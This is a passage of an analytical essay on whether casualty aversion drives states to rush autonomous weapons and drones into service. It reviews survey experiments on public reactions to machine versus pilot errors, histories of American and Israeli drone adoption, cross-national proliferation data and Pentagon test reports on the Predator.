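Democracies also shift danger between groups. During the Vietnam War, the United States drafted men selectively until it introduced a lottery in late 1969. Atkinson et al. found that under the selective system, deaths were 32% higher in counties where elections were uncompetitive than in counties where they were close. The difference disappeared after the lottery began. Atkinson et al. conclude that the government had been protecting the voters it most needed, and argue that losing this ability pushed it towards a strategy that led to fewer deaths. The evidence for the second claim seems weaker because American troops were already leaving Vietnam in 1969. The withdrawal is less of a problem for the comparison between counties.

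Yagil Levy's *Israel's Death Hierarchy* describes a longer shift. According to the publisher's summary, quoted in Moore's *Civilian Casualties, Democracy & Wealthy Countries*, Israel at first risked soldiers from privileged classes more than other soldiers or civilians. As sensitivity to casualties grew, it moved the risk towards civilians and soldiers from poorer backgrounds. Later, its use of heavy firepower put enemy civilians at the bottom of the hierarchy.

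Moore, who had not yet read the book, argued from the summary that leaders of rich democracies should be especially willing to use weapons that spare their own soldiers and endanger civilians elsewhere, partly because foreign civilians can't vote. *Restraint or Propellant?* offers some support, finding that in wars between states from 1900 to 2003, democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000 noncombatants. But this finding is about whole wars, so it can't show what a democracy would do about a weapon that sometimes hits civilians by mistake.

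Surveys suggest that voters care about foreign civilians, though less than about their own troops. According to *Not Just a War Theory*, most Americans would risk some soldiers' lives to prevent a larger number of civilian deaths, but they still strongly favoured protecting American soldiers. In experiments by Johns and Davies, civilian casualties moderately reduced support for military action. The effect hardly changed when the researchers described the victims in more humanising terms or varied their religion.

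In the testing calculation, these attitudes put *W* for civilians below *V* but above zero, which fits the hurry view. But *V* varies among soldiers from the same country. The Russian government may have given very little weight to the deaths of prisoners, and before the lottery the American government apparently gave more weight to soldiers from politically useful counties. A government may therefore be in no hurry to replace the soldiers it finds easiest to lose with autonomous weapons, even if it is very sensitive to the deaths of others.

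### What leaders believe

Leaders act on the public reaction they expect, and they may misjudge it. In Feaver and Gelpi's prewar survey, military officers and civilian leaders gave lower average figures for acceptable deaths than the public did. A few huge answers inflated the public's mean, so the gap probably exaggerates the difference between typical members of each group. Feaver and Gelpi concluded that the casualty-averse American public was a "myth". Officials who believe such a myth may rush out a weapon to satisfy a demand that voters are not making. Klarevas worried about the opposite mistake. Feaver was serving on the National Security Council by 2006, and Klarevas thought the administration was hearing that Americans would accept large losses as long as they expected to win.

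Foreign leaders misjudge publics too. Darren Filson and Suzanne Werner, whom Horowitz and his co-authors cite, argue that autocracies sometimes start wars and then lose them because they underestimate how long a democracy will fight. The same mistake could lead a government to expect a democratic rival to rush robots into service, and Scharre fears that this kind of false belief could start a race to the bottom.

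Tolerance for deaths seems to vary at least as much between wars, and between groups of soldiers, as it does between countries, although nobody has measured all three on one scale. This complicates any argument that sorts states into tolerant and averse ones. A democracy may be sensitive to every death among volunteers it sends to a distant conflict, yet accept enormous losses if an invader threatens its existence.

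## How people judge deaths caused by machines

In the testing calculation above, a government that counted each soldier killed by its own machine as two killed by the enemy tested for 10.4 months instead of 6.9. Casualty aversion favours testing if voters judge deaths that way. Most of the relevant experiments instead measure how much people support a strike before anyone has died.

### How much support comes from sparing soldiers

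In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Schulzke (2018) gave Americans a mock news story about a planned US attack on al Qaeda training camps in Yemen. The attack would use drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers, depending on the version, and readers rated the plan on a seven-point scale. They ran the experiment with a representative sample of 1,000 adults and again with 1,202 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online labour market.

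The odds of giving the plan a higher rating were 28% lower for paratroopers than for drones in the representative sample, and about 35% lower in the second sample. Readers of the paratrooper story expected more American deaths but about the same chance of success and of civilian deaths, so Walsh and Schulzke attribute the gap to soldiers' safety. The drone story stated that no American would be at risk, which may have produced the difference in expected American deaths. Support followed a similar pattern in an earlier experiment without this statement.

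Drones had no significant advantage over crewed aircraft. Enemies have rarely shot down American pilots in recent wars, and readers seem to have regarded air strikes as fairly safe already. This matters for autonomous weapons because many would replace remote pilots who are in no danger. In an earlier study of more than 3,000 Americans, Walsh and Schulzke (2015), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, found that using drones affected support about as much as a respondent's gender did, which they thought was too little to tip public opinion in most cases.

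Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025), in *Comparative public attitudes about drone strikes*, took the Yemen story to Italy, Poland and Germany, with 5,485 respondents in four surveys during 2022. They also separated the drone from the reminder about soldiers' safety. These are the averages for all four surveys together, on scales from 1 to 7:

| Planned attack | Support for it | How likely deaths among own troops seemed |
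|---|---|---|
| Paratroopers | 3.77 | 5.07 |
| Drones | 4.00 | 3.99 |
| Drones, with a reminder that no soldiers are at risk | 4.06 | 3.46 |

The reminder made deaths seem less likely but hardly changed support. Even the full difference between paratroopers and drones with the reminder was only 0.14 standard deviations. This difference came mainly from Poland and one of the two Italian surveys, and it was not significant in Germany. Poland borders Ukraine, so its respondents may have been thinking about a nearer war, but we can't tell from a single country whether this was the reason.

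Other respondents read the reminder and then a sentence saying that drone strikes had often killed civilians. Their support was 0.27 standard deviations lower, a drop about twice the size of the gain from replacing paratroopers with drones. (The article describes this as a drop of more than one point, but its effect size implies about 0.6.) A sentence saying that the targets might not be confirmed terrorists lowered support by 0.23 standard deviations. The paratrooper story included no such warnings, so the results don't show that Europeans would rather send soldiers once they think about civilians. The results are consistent with Johns and Davies's finding that civilian casualties reduce support for force.

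### Mistakes by software and mistakes by pilots

The drones in those stories had human pilots. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) asked 999 Americans to choose between a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one. In their story, a commander in a UN-backed operation wants to strike a suspected Boko Haram camp in a Nigerian village. Either drone might mistake civilians for insurgents, but both keep the UN troops out of danger, so the troops' safety can't explain which one people choose.

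Only 7% of people chose the autonomous drone when the story gave no figures for the risk of hitting civilians. The odds of choosing it were twice as high in a second group, which read that both drones carried equal risk (*p* = 0.034). In a third group, which read that the piloted drone was modestly more likely to hit civilians, the odds were ten times those in the second (*p* < 0.001). The odds were not significantly higher in a fourth group, which read that the autonomous drone had a larger advantage (odds ratio 1.24 relative to the third group, *p* = 0.308). Starting from 7%, these ratios imply that roughly 13%, 61% and 66% of people chose the autonomous drone in the three groups that were told about the risk.

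These figures roughly indicate how much worse people consider a machine's mistake than a pilot's. At equal risk, almost nine in ten chose the pilot, although someone who minded a civilian death equally whether software or a pilot caused it would have no reason, on that ground, to prefer either drone. Most people chose the machine once it was modestly more accurate, so many must give its mistakes only a little extra weight. About a third still chose the pilot when the machine was much more accurate, and better test results within that range would not have persuaded them.

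A government that follows public opinion therefore has a reason to test whether its weapon makes fewer mistakes than a human operator. It has much less reason to keep testing once it can claim a small advantage, because a bigger one wins few additional supporters. The claim might also win support without good evidence behind it, since these respondents simply read the figures. They had little other information and had to pick one of two drones, so the figures probably had more influence than a Pentagon statement would.

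The same three researchers and Anja Dahlmann later ran a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China (Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Mind over Metal*). They varied the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, and the type of enemy had no significant effect. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

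If that holds up, differing public reactions to the risk of error are unlikely to explain differences in how much these four states test. China's higher baseline could still mean weaker pressure on its government, though the usual doubts about political surveys in China apply. The summary gives no effect sizes, so it isn't clear how similar the countries' responses were.

People also don't judge weapons only by the number of deaths. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too Brutal for War*, found that respondents often preferred operations with weapons they favoured, even when operations with weapons they disliked were more effective or less lethal. If people come to dislike autonomous weapons, a good safety record may not make them popular.

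### Who gets the blame

Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, come closer to measuring punishment. They ran three experiments on a representative American sample and asked how much people blamed a drone's operator when a mistake killed civilians. The more autonomous the drone was, the less people blamed the operator. Autonomy had little effect on how reliable people thought the drone was.

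A finding that people blame operators less for deaths caused by autonomous weapons doesn't show whether the rest of the blame shifts to the officials who approved the weapons or disappears. Those officials have more reason to test the weapons if the blame shifts to them, and less if it disappears.

In one survey of 1,037 people for *Algorithmic Aversion?*, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths caused by an autonomous drone than by a piloted one. But people who thought so were no less likely to choose the autonomous drone. In the main experiment, support didn't rise significantly when the story added that officers would answer for unlawful deaths. People evidently notice that responsibility is unclear, but it doesn't seem to affect whether they want the weapon used.

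Whether a death was foreseeable may matter more. Inkstick's *Do Civilian Deaths Reduce Support for the Pentagon* describes a dissertation by Roblin, who ran six experiments on civilian deaths. Support for force was lower when the deaths were foreseeable than when they were accidental, and lowest when they were intentional. Roblin wasn't studying weapons testing, but a malfunction that ordinary trials would have exposed is arguably foreseeable. Voters could therefore blame a government for a death they would otherwise have excused, but only if they find out that it skipped the trials.

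Kahn and colleagues note that psychologists have also found that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are the same. If soldiers die while a weapon is still in trials, the government has failed to act, but the enemy who killed them is an obvious target for blame. If the weapon is fielded and kills soldiers by mistake, their deaths result from the government's decision to field it. An official worried about blame would then lean towards more testing, possibly more than would save the most lives.

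But none of these experiments compares a soldier killed by the enemy with one killed by their own side's autonomous weapon. The testing calculation depends on that comparison, so its doubled weight is still an assumption.

Research on military personnel doesn't fill the gap. Macdonald and Schneider's air controllers were choosing between kinds of human pilot, and Lushenko's survey didn't ask officers whom they would blame for civilian deaths. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* reports a shortage of evidence even on soldiers' trust in AI. Kahn and colleagues found that West Point cadets doing an aircraft identification task were better than 702 members of the public at judging when to rely on an algorithm. Soldiers may therefore react differently from civilians when a machine fails, but relying on advice is very different from blaming someone for a death.

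### What people read into a weapon

When an experimenter changes one detail of a story, readers may also change their assumptions about other details. Someone who reads "autonomous drone" may also picture a less accurate weapon, and the experimenter then can't tell whether the reader is reacting to the autonomy or the assumed inaccuracy. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, use the term "information equivalence" for the condition that avoids this problem, in which every version of the story leaves readers with the same beliefs about everything except the detail under study.

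Suppose that a person's support for a strike is *bA* + *cR*. Here *A* is 1 for an autonomous drone and 0 for a piloted one, and *R* is the risk of error that the person imagines. The measured difference between the two drones is then

*b* + *c*(*R*₁ − *R*₀),

where *R*₁ is the imagined risk for the autonomous drone and *R*₀ the risk for the piloted one. Only *b* is an attitude to autonomy itself. The second term is certainly not zero. When Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked 300 other Americans to guess the risks in their Nigerian story, the average guesses were about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one.

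Telling readers that the risks are equal should remove the second term. In the main experiment, this raised support for the autonomous drone from 7% to roughly 13%. In log odds, that is about a quarter of the way from 7% to an even split. The remaining three quarters could come from dislike of autonomy or from other guesses readers made, such as that the autonomous drone is worse at destroying the camp. Some readers may also not have believed that the risks were equal.

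The same problem affects the experiments on soldiers' safety. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (2020) points out that leaders may choose drones for conflicts in which ground troops would be in most danger. A reader who knows this will imagine a different conflict when they see the word "drone". The article argues that earlier research may therefore overstate how much support drones add. To address this, it extends Walsh and Schulzke's design in three new experiments. The original effect was already modest, so any downward correction would leave little of it.

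### Imagined strikes and real accidents

A survey question about an invented strike lacks the photographs of the dead and the opposition politicians demanding a resignation that can follow a real one. If voters take their cues from politicians, as Berinsky argues, the reaction to a real accident will depend partly on who makes an issue of it. Many people also have no settled opinion about autonomous weapons. In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Horowitz warned that answers to open-ended questions can be unstable for this reason, and that a person who opposes autonomous weapons may just oppose weapons in general.

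Experimenters can also tell respondents who or what made the mistake, but after a real accident this may be disputed for months. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that information. With more autonomous weapons, people are also likely to mistake a software error for a crew error, and a government that wants to protect a program could blame the crew.

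Real accidents could provoke more or less anger than these experiments imply. Pictures and grieving families could make people much angrier, but people who already guess that an autonomous drone has a 55% risk of misidentifying its targets may not be very surprised when one does. The stories also don't resemble a long war. Most describe a single strike on militants in a distant country, and Walsh and Schulzke caution that support at the start of a war may not last. A public that has lost thousands of soldiers may care far more about a weapon that could replace them than readers of the Yemen story did.

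### When a rival has the weapon

Polls suggest another reason for leaders to hurry. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (September 2025) reported a Gallup survey in which 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it. Support rose when the question supposed that another country was developing them. An American experiment from 2015, summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), also found more support when other countries or violent groups were building such weapons. Support was 61% if autonomous weapons protected American soldiers and worked better than the alternatives, and 41% if they were for attack and worked no better. Because both the purpose and the performance differed, the 20-point gap can't be attributed to protecting soldiers alone.

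People can want a weapon because China has one without wanting it fielded untested. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) describes a February 2026 poll in which only 21% of Americans supported both developing and deploying weapons under AI control, while 49% preferred research without deployment. In the same poll, 54% were very concerned about AI errors in high-stakes military situations with no human to intervene, and 53% about other nations using military AI against the United States, so a leader could cite public concern to argue for either caution or deployment.

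Public opinion gives leaders reasons both to test autonomous weapons more and to field them sooner, but the reason to test has better experimental support. People respond strongly to the risk that a weapon will hit civilians but only weakly to the prospect that it will spare soldiers, and the argument that unequal tolerance for losses leads states to test less depends on the second response. Fear of rivals is a more plausible source of haste, although pollsters asked about building the weapons, not about shortening trials.

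The two pressures also act at different times. A leader who fields a weapon early can announce at once that the country has caught up with its rival. Voters can punish the leader for inadequate testing only if the weapon later fails, the failure becomes public, and someone shows that more testing would have caught the fault. An accident far behind enemy lines may never become public, whereas one among the army's own troops leaves witnesses and bereaved families at home.

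## Whether fear of casualties put drones into service

If fear of casualties makes states rush weapons into service, there is probably evidence of it in the history of drones, which many kinds of state have built or bought. Governments were replacing crewed aircraft with drones long before anyone polled the public about autonomous weapons. People on the ground piloted most of these drones, so they are only a rough guide to autonomous weapons. But their history shows what governments actually decided, which surveys about imagined strikes can't.

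### Two accounts of where drones came from

In *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025), Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, who had earlier surveyed air controllers about drones, examined why the United States owns the particular uncrewed weapons it does. They interviewed senior decision-makers, read military doctrine and used process tracing, which means following a decision step by step to see whether a suspected cause affected it. They included mines, missiles and satellites because a military that wants to keep people out of danger can buy those instead of drones.

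At the book's launch at the Hoover Institution, Schneider said the most important cause was service identity, which is each armed service's idea of what it is and how it should fight. Where that idea gave little guidance about new technology, the services relied on two beliefs. One was that new technology occasionally transforms war, to the advantage of those who adopt it early. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, promoted this belief by cultivating officers and academics. The other was that Americans will support a war only if few Americans die in it. Macdonald thinks the second belief was harder to change because officers had acquired it in Vietnam, while Marshall's had to be taught.

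Weiss (2017), in *How to become a first mover?*, also uses process tracing, but studies drones in Israel and the United States from the 1970s. According to Weiss, security threats first led the two states to take an interest in drones. Technology then came from other countries and industries, while existing weapons programs and disputes over who would gain or lose from drones held them back. Weiss's summary of the causes does not include fear of casualties.

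The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Weiss deliberately left out cultural explanations, such as what officers absorb from their organisations, but Schneider and Macdonald think the casualty belief spread in this way. Weiss also starts in the 1970s, because today's best-known drones descend from Israeli designs of that decade, and so leaves out the American drones of the 1960s, which are some of the best evidence for the casualty explanation.

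Schneider and Macdonald's argument also has a weakness. In his review of *The Hand Behind Unmanned* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, Wes Hutto calls their causal process "somewhat ambiguous". Schneider and Macdonald credit individual champions who promoted a technology at the right moment, but in their own narrative the champions succeed only when a war or political shock favors them. If the attacks of September 11, 2001 would have led any plausible set of officials to buy drones, the beliefs of the officials in office explain much less.

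### Captured pilots and the Lightning Bug

The wish to remove pilots from aircraft predates the Vietnam War. *Remote Controlled Restraint* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019) quotes a 1954 history of a US Air Force drone unit that describes pilots as "the costliest ingredient of the weapon" and aircraft, unlike human life, as expendable.

In 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and put its captured pilot, Francis Gary Powers, on trial. The Air Force then paid the Ryan company to turn a target drone into a reconnaissance aircraft, the Lightning Bug. According to the Hoover Institution podcast that accompanies Schneider and Macdonald's book, the Lightning Bug and its successor flew over 4,000 missions in the Vietnam War. They photographed missile sites and prison camps, checked bomb damage in bad weather and served as bait for enemy defences. Soviet-made missiles had made pilots much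 more likely to be shot down and captured, while American support for the war was falling.

James Roche, secretary of the Air Force from 2001 to 2005, is one of their witnesses. He told them about search-and-rescue work in Vietnam and about "crying at night" over airmen who could not be picked up. But his drone story is about finding the enemy. A pre-programmed drone disappeared over Haiphong for about an hour and came back with photographs of patrol boats that the North Vietnamese were hiding under a hospital, where nobody had thought to look. Roche recalled this decades later, after about 17 years at Northrop Grumman, a maker of drones, so it is hard to say which experience mattered more.

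Governments also had a diplomatic reason to prefer drones. During the Cold War, Lin-Greenberg writes, the United States generally refused to acknowledge drones that communist states had shot down, even when those states paraded the wreckage. It often escalated when it lost a crewed aircraft, though usually only with a strongly worded message. Russia behaved similarly in 2015. It denied losing a drone that Turkey had shot down in October, but after Turkey downed a crewed jet in November and a Russian pilot died, Russia bombarded Turkish-backed rebels in Syria and announced sanctions. A jet is worth more than a drone, so the pilot's death may not explain the whole difference. Still, the two incidents suggest that even a government with little to fear from voters may find a dead pilot harder to ignore than a lost drone.

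Fear of casualties does not easily explain what happened after Vietnam. Weiss quotes the historian Richard Whittle as saying that "no large constituency for drones ever developed within the military". If officers came home convinced that the public would not tolerate casualties, we might have expected them to become that constituency. Schneider and Macdonald answer that this conviction led the military to other ways of limiting American losses. By 1972 American bombers were dropping more precise bombs from safer heights. In the 1980s the Army adopted a doctrine called AirLand Battle, which aimed at short, overwhelming campaigns with few American deaths. In the 1990s much of the money went to cruise missiles and other precision weapons.

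That is plausible, but it means that fear of casualties predicts only that a military will look for some way to fight from a distance, not necessarily with drones. AirLand Battle did call for remotely piloted aircraft. But according to the podcast, the Warsaw Pact also outnumbered NATO three to one in Europe, and the Pentagon could not afford to match it soldier for soldier. An army in that position would want better sensors and longer-range weapons even if its public didn't mind casualties.

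### Israel's losses and an American purchase

In the war of October 1973, Israel lost about a hundred aircraft in less than three weeks, many of them to Soviet-made missiles. It then developed small reconnaissance drones. Weiss notes that American drone development exceeded all the Israeli programs combined in both cost and capability. But in Lebanon in 1982, Israel used its drones to help find Syrian missile batteries, which crewed aircraft then destroyed.

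Israel may have used drones to save its pilots, as a small democracy in which many families have someone in uniform. Weiss's explanation, a threat to the country's security, fits the same facts. Losing a hundred aircraft would alarm any small air force surrounded by enemies, and trained pilots are a scarce military asset, apart from any concern for their lives. The way Israel used the drones slightly favours Weiss's explanation, because pilots still flew against the missiles and the drones only accompanied them, though knowing where the missiles were presumably kept some pilots alive.

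The United States bought Israeli drone technology soon afterwards, and this case best supports the casualty explanation. In October 1983 a suicide bomber killed 241 American service members at their barracks in Beirut. Within weeks Syrian forces shot down US Navy aircraft over Lebanon and captured an airman. The Navy and Marines recommended buying an Israeli system, which became the Pioneer drone. Schneider and Macdonald say that the Navy and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted it chiefly to replace risky reconnaissance flights by pilots and to watch over troops and ships, not to guide attacks as Israel had done.

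The two militaries wanted similar machines for different purposes, and the American one, which had just lost aircrew and marines, stressed protecting its people. In 1984 Weinberger also announced a list of conditions for sending troops into combat, including reasonable assurance of public support, which shows how much such losses concerned officials. But American battleships soon used the Pioneer to spot targets for their guns, which a navy would find valuable whatever it thought about casualties. The losses in Lebanon probably explain when the Americans bought the drone, but they could buy it only because Israel already had one that worked, as Weiss's emphasis on technology transfer would suggest.

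### The slow acceptance of the Predator

The Predator, the drone that became a symbol of American counterterrorism, first flew in 1994. Its maker, General Atomics, had seen drones at work in Israel and spent a good deal of its own money before there was much demand from the Pentagon. That early investment gives some support to Hall and Coyne's *The Political Economy of Drones*, which explains American drones through the interplay of political and private economic interests. But the company still needed a buyer, and Schneider thinks its venture would probably have failed without the attacks of 2001.

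Some important supporters of drones had seen people lost or endangered. William Perry, who as defense secretary gave the Air Force responsibility for operating the Predator in 1996, had worked during the Vietnam War on an uncrewed listening system for the Army, which was losing too many intelligence officers at its listening posts. General John Jumper was closely involved when an American fighter was shot down over Bosnia in 1995 and its pilot had to be rescued. Schneider reports that this experience led Jumper to consider drones as an alternative. Jumper was a fighter pilot, as were many of the officers who bought drones over the following decades, which would be surprising if pilots were simply defending their jobs.

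However, the timing suggests that fear of casualties was not enough to put armed drones into service. Officials announcing the first air strikes of the 1991 Gulf War, years before the Predator existed, said that planners had taken great care to minimise American casualties (the announcement opens the Hoover Institution podcast episode *American Primacy and the Information Revolution*). In 1993 the deaths of 18 Americans in Somalia helped to end the US mission there. Yet resistance within the services to arming the Predator continued until 2001, according to a later episode, and collapsed after the September 11 attacks. Americans are unlikely to have become less willing to accept casualties that autumn, but the government now urgently wanted to find and kill particular people in places where it was politically difficult to send forces.

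Schneider and Macdonald can reply that a belief about casualties has little effect in peacetime, when few soldiers are dying. They also describe war as the main reason the services' habits loosen. The reply is fair, but it makes the effect of the belief very hard to separate from the effect of war, because either would lead us to expect drones to spread once fighting starts.

Rhodes, reviewing *The Hand Behind Unmanned* for the Australian Army's research centre, argues that the book pays too little attention to what commanders needed. The Predator was not especially advanced, but it could watch one place for longer than crewed aircraft could, week after week. Commanders would have wanted that even if they had been indifferent to pilots' lives.

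In a 2026 review of *The Hand Behind Unmanned* for the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, the defence entrepreneur Robert Coventry objects that the book contains almost nothing about the CIA, which pioneered the use of the Predator. The comparison would have been helpful because the agency had no tradition of fighter pilots to protect, and so should have adopted drones faster if service identity slowed their adoption. It also had few pilots to lose, so if fear of casualties sped adoption up, the CIA's interest before 2001 needs some other explanation.

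The Navy answers to the same voters as the Air Force, and its own aviators had been shot down over Lebanon. But Michael Horowitz, who moderated the launch in March 2025, said that the Navy had never had a formal acquisition program for an armed drone. It had planned an attack drone for its aircraft carriers, then turned it into a tanker for refuelling other aircraft. Public attitudes to casualties can't explain why two services of one country behaved so differently. The difference might come from the services' identities, or from their different missions after 2001, when the Air Force was supporting troops in two land wars.

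### Which states acquired armed drones

A history of two democracies can't show whether countries less averse to casualties behave differently. In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) assembled the first systematic data on the spread of drones across countries. They found that democracies and autocracies were both more likely to develop armed drone programs than regimes that combine features of the two. Countries facing territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek drones of any kind, and technological capacity strongly predicted whether a country would get the most sophisticated ones.

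Fear of casualties explains at most half of this pattern. Fuhrmann and Horowitz suggest that autocracies have their own incentives, and an autocrat's distrust of soldiers, discussed earlier, could be one. But once we allow each kind of regime a separate motive, democracies' interest in drones is no longer much evidence that they fear casualties, since they might want drones for the same reasons as other states.

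*Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) followed countries year by year from 1994 to 2019. Regime type had no significant effect on whether countries pursued or obtained armed drones up to 2010. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely to pursue them and to obtain them. The researchers attribute the change to China, which began exporting armed drones and made them much easier for non-democracies to get. States that sought status were also more likely to pursue armed drones.

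The apparent conflict between these results and the 2017 study could come from how regimes are grouped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of democracies, 35% of autocracies and 5% of mixed regimes have armed drone programs, and that autocracies and mixed regimes are equally common. Then 20% of all non-democracies have programs, so comparing them with democracies shows no difference.

*China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (2020), a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann that Majalla republished, names only three countries with armed drones before 2011: the United States, Britain and Israel. All three are democracies, which fits the casualty explanation but is weak evidence that regime type mattered. If half of the countries capable of building such drones were democracies, the first three owners would all be democracies by chance one time in eight. With so few owners,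 the absence of a significant effect before 2011 is also weak evidence that regime type didn't matter.

The period from 2011 to 2019 is more informative. Of the 18 countries that acquired armed drones in those years, 11 bought them from China, while the United States exported them only to France. The United States had long restricted its sales under the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement from 1987. Once China began selling drones with fewer restrictions, non-democracies bought them readily, so at least some of the democracies' earlier lead probably came from access to the technology. This is also a reason to be careful with Sauer and Schörnig's earlier count, in which most owners of larger drones were democracies.

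China has since lost its lead. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), which records 633 transfers of military drones between 1995 and September 2023, shows Chinese sales peaking in 2014 and Turkey becoming the largest supplier by 2021. From 2018, Turkey, China and the United States together made 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries. Turkey made 65% of these sales, China 26% and the United States 8%. All six countries that acquired military drones for the first time in 2022 bought the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, which was quick to deliver and had received good publicity from wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Turkey has sold it to democracies such as Poland as well as to autocracies, so the tilt towards non-democracies in the data to 2019 may not have lasted.

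The users of drones have also changed. Schwartz, Chin and Bartos report in Lawfare that American operations caused the vast majority of deaths from drone strikes between 2009 and 2018 but only 16% in 2021. Lauren Kahn describes a shift from aircraft like the Predator towards large numbers of cheap, accurate and increasingly autonomous weapons, and says the United States has now joined it (*The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran*, 2026). In Sudan's civil war, drones have supplemented traditional weapons rather than replaced them, according to Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment. An army that uses drones in this way gains firepower but doesn't necessarily take any of its soldiers out of danger.

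These studies all use regime type as a substitute for casualty sensitivity. It is a poor one, because it treats a democracy fighting for survival the same as a democracy on a peacekeeping mission. A better test would compare countries that face similar threats and can buy drones from the same sellers, but whose publics or leaders react differently to deaths.

### What officials in three democracies wanted

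Bennett's (2024) doctoral thesis at University College Dublin, *Changing the Calculus of War*, examines motives more directly. Bennett studies Australia, Britain and Israel, considering the United States a poor basis for generalising because its military budget is so large and it fights in so many places. Using official documents and surveys, Bennett compares three reasons for developing and using remote and autonomous systems: political and military elites' fear of casualties, economic gain, and strategic advantage. Bennett concludes that fear of casualties explains the British and Israeli cases, while Australian elites probably cared more about strategic advantage.

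The Australian result shows that the method can identify motives other than avoiding casualties, and it fits a country that has to watch a vast area of ocean with a small population. Still, officials' explanations may flatter them. "We bought it to protect our soldiers" is easier to defend in public than "we bought it because our rivals did" or "because it will support jobs in the minister's district". Bennett and Weiss also disagree about Israel, but Weiss asks how Israel came to develop drones in the 1970s, while Bennett asks why elites in modern democracies develop and use them. A state could start building drones because missiles threatened its air force, and later value them mainly because they keep soldiers alive.

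### How far the record supports the casualty explanation

Fear of casualties seems to have influenced American choices at particular moments, most clearly after the losses in Lebanon, and to have led some influential people to support drones. It explains much less about which states acquired armed drones, for which threats, technical ability and willing sellers matter more. Bennett's findings on Britain and Israel suggest that the American episodes aren't unique, but the study included no autocracies, so we can't tell whether the motive is limited to democracies.

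The belief could also have this influence without being true. Schneider joined the Air Force in 2005 and learned as a young officer that casualties destroy public support for wars. She discovered only in graduate school that later research had qualified this. If other officers learned the same lesson, the American military may have bought equipment on the assumption that the public was more averse to casualties than it was.

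Where fear of casualties shaped the design of drones, it favoured remote control over autonomy. Schneider and Macdonald argue that it favoured aircraft that kept operators away from the enemy but in control, and that could circle for hours, giving people time to avoid killing civilians or their own troops. The resulting systems were expensive, needed a lot of ground support and had limited automation. The belief in military revolutions, by contrast, favoured striking targets soon after finding them, and that speed is a large part of the case for autonomous weapons. A military that mainly wanted to protect its pilots could get most of that protection by having them fly the aircraft from a distant base.

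All of this evidence concerns why states acquired drones, not how much they tested them. If two countries bought the same drone in 2015, and one flew it in combat the next month while the other spent three years on trials, they would look the same in the cross-national data on acquisition. A government that fears casualties might well buy early and then test for a long time, particularly if the drone will fly over its own troops.

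## How much testing uncrewed weapons received before use

The United States publishes more than most countries about how its weapons perform in trials. The Pentagon's independent testing office is usually called DOT&E, after its head, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. We can use its reports to reconstruct what the Pentagon knew about its best-known drones when it sent them to war.

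### The Predator and Global Hawk

The Predator began as a technology demonstration, which lends prototypes to commanders to find out whether they are useful. After the demonstration ended in 1996, the Air Force kept the leftover aircraft on operations almost continuously. According to DOT&E's *Annual Report FY2001* (2002), the first system built to the production standard arrived only in April 2000, and the operational test took place that October. By then Predators had flown in the Kosovo war.

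For the test, 58 people operated four aircraft from a base in Nevada, and the main event was a week of flying around the clock. Bad weather grounded the aircraft three times, the crews could not use the range for a day, and flying hours fell to nearly half of those planned. The crews did not fly with the de-icing wings because the program office had found an unsafe flight profile.

DOT&E still considered the testing sufficient to conclude that the Predator was "not operationally effective or suitable". The drone's errors in locating targets were about twice what the requirement allowed. The Air Force wanted a Predator over an area 400 nautical miles away 75% of the time. The test data suggested that 60% was achievable, but only with a handover procedure that the local commander banned soon afterwards. Aircraft needed preventive maintenance every 19.4 hours on average, although a single flight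 was supposed to last at least 20. The Air Force's own testers saw the same problems but judged the drone more favorably, calling it "effective, but not without limitations and difficulties".

The Predator seemed to do much better in the field. DOT&E attributed this to commanders using it within its known limits, for instance by avoiding bad weather, and to crews inventing workarounds for many of its faults. Many of the important faults that assessments had identified between 1995 and 2000 appeared again in the test, despite years of real operations.

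The armed version had even less formal testing. DOT&E's *RQ/MQ-1 and MQ-9 Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) System* notes that the October 2000 test covered only the unarmed reconnaissance drone. During 2001 the Air Force fired Hellfire anti-tank missiles from Predators in flights it described as experimental, and DOT&E received no results from them. The Air Force then used the armed drones in combat. Whittle (2011) presents this as a success for fast acquisition, in which senior officers knew from experience what they needed and gave the job to Big Safari, an Air Force office that worked quickly. The risk was probably smaller than the lack of testing suggests, because the Hellfire already existed and a person chose each target. A weapon that finds its own targets would have had many more unknowns to test.

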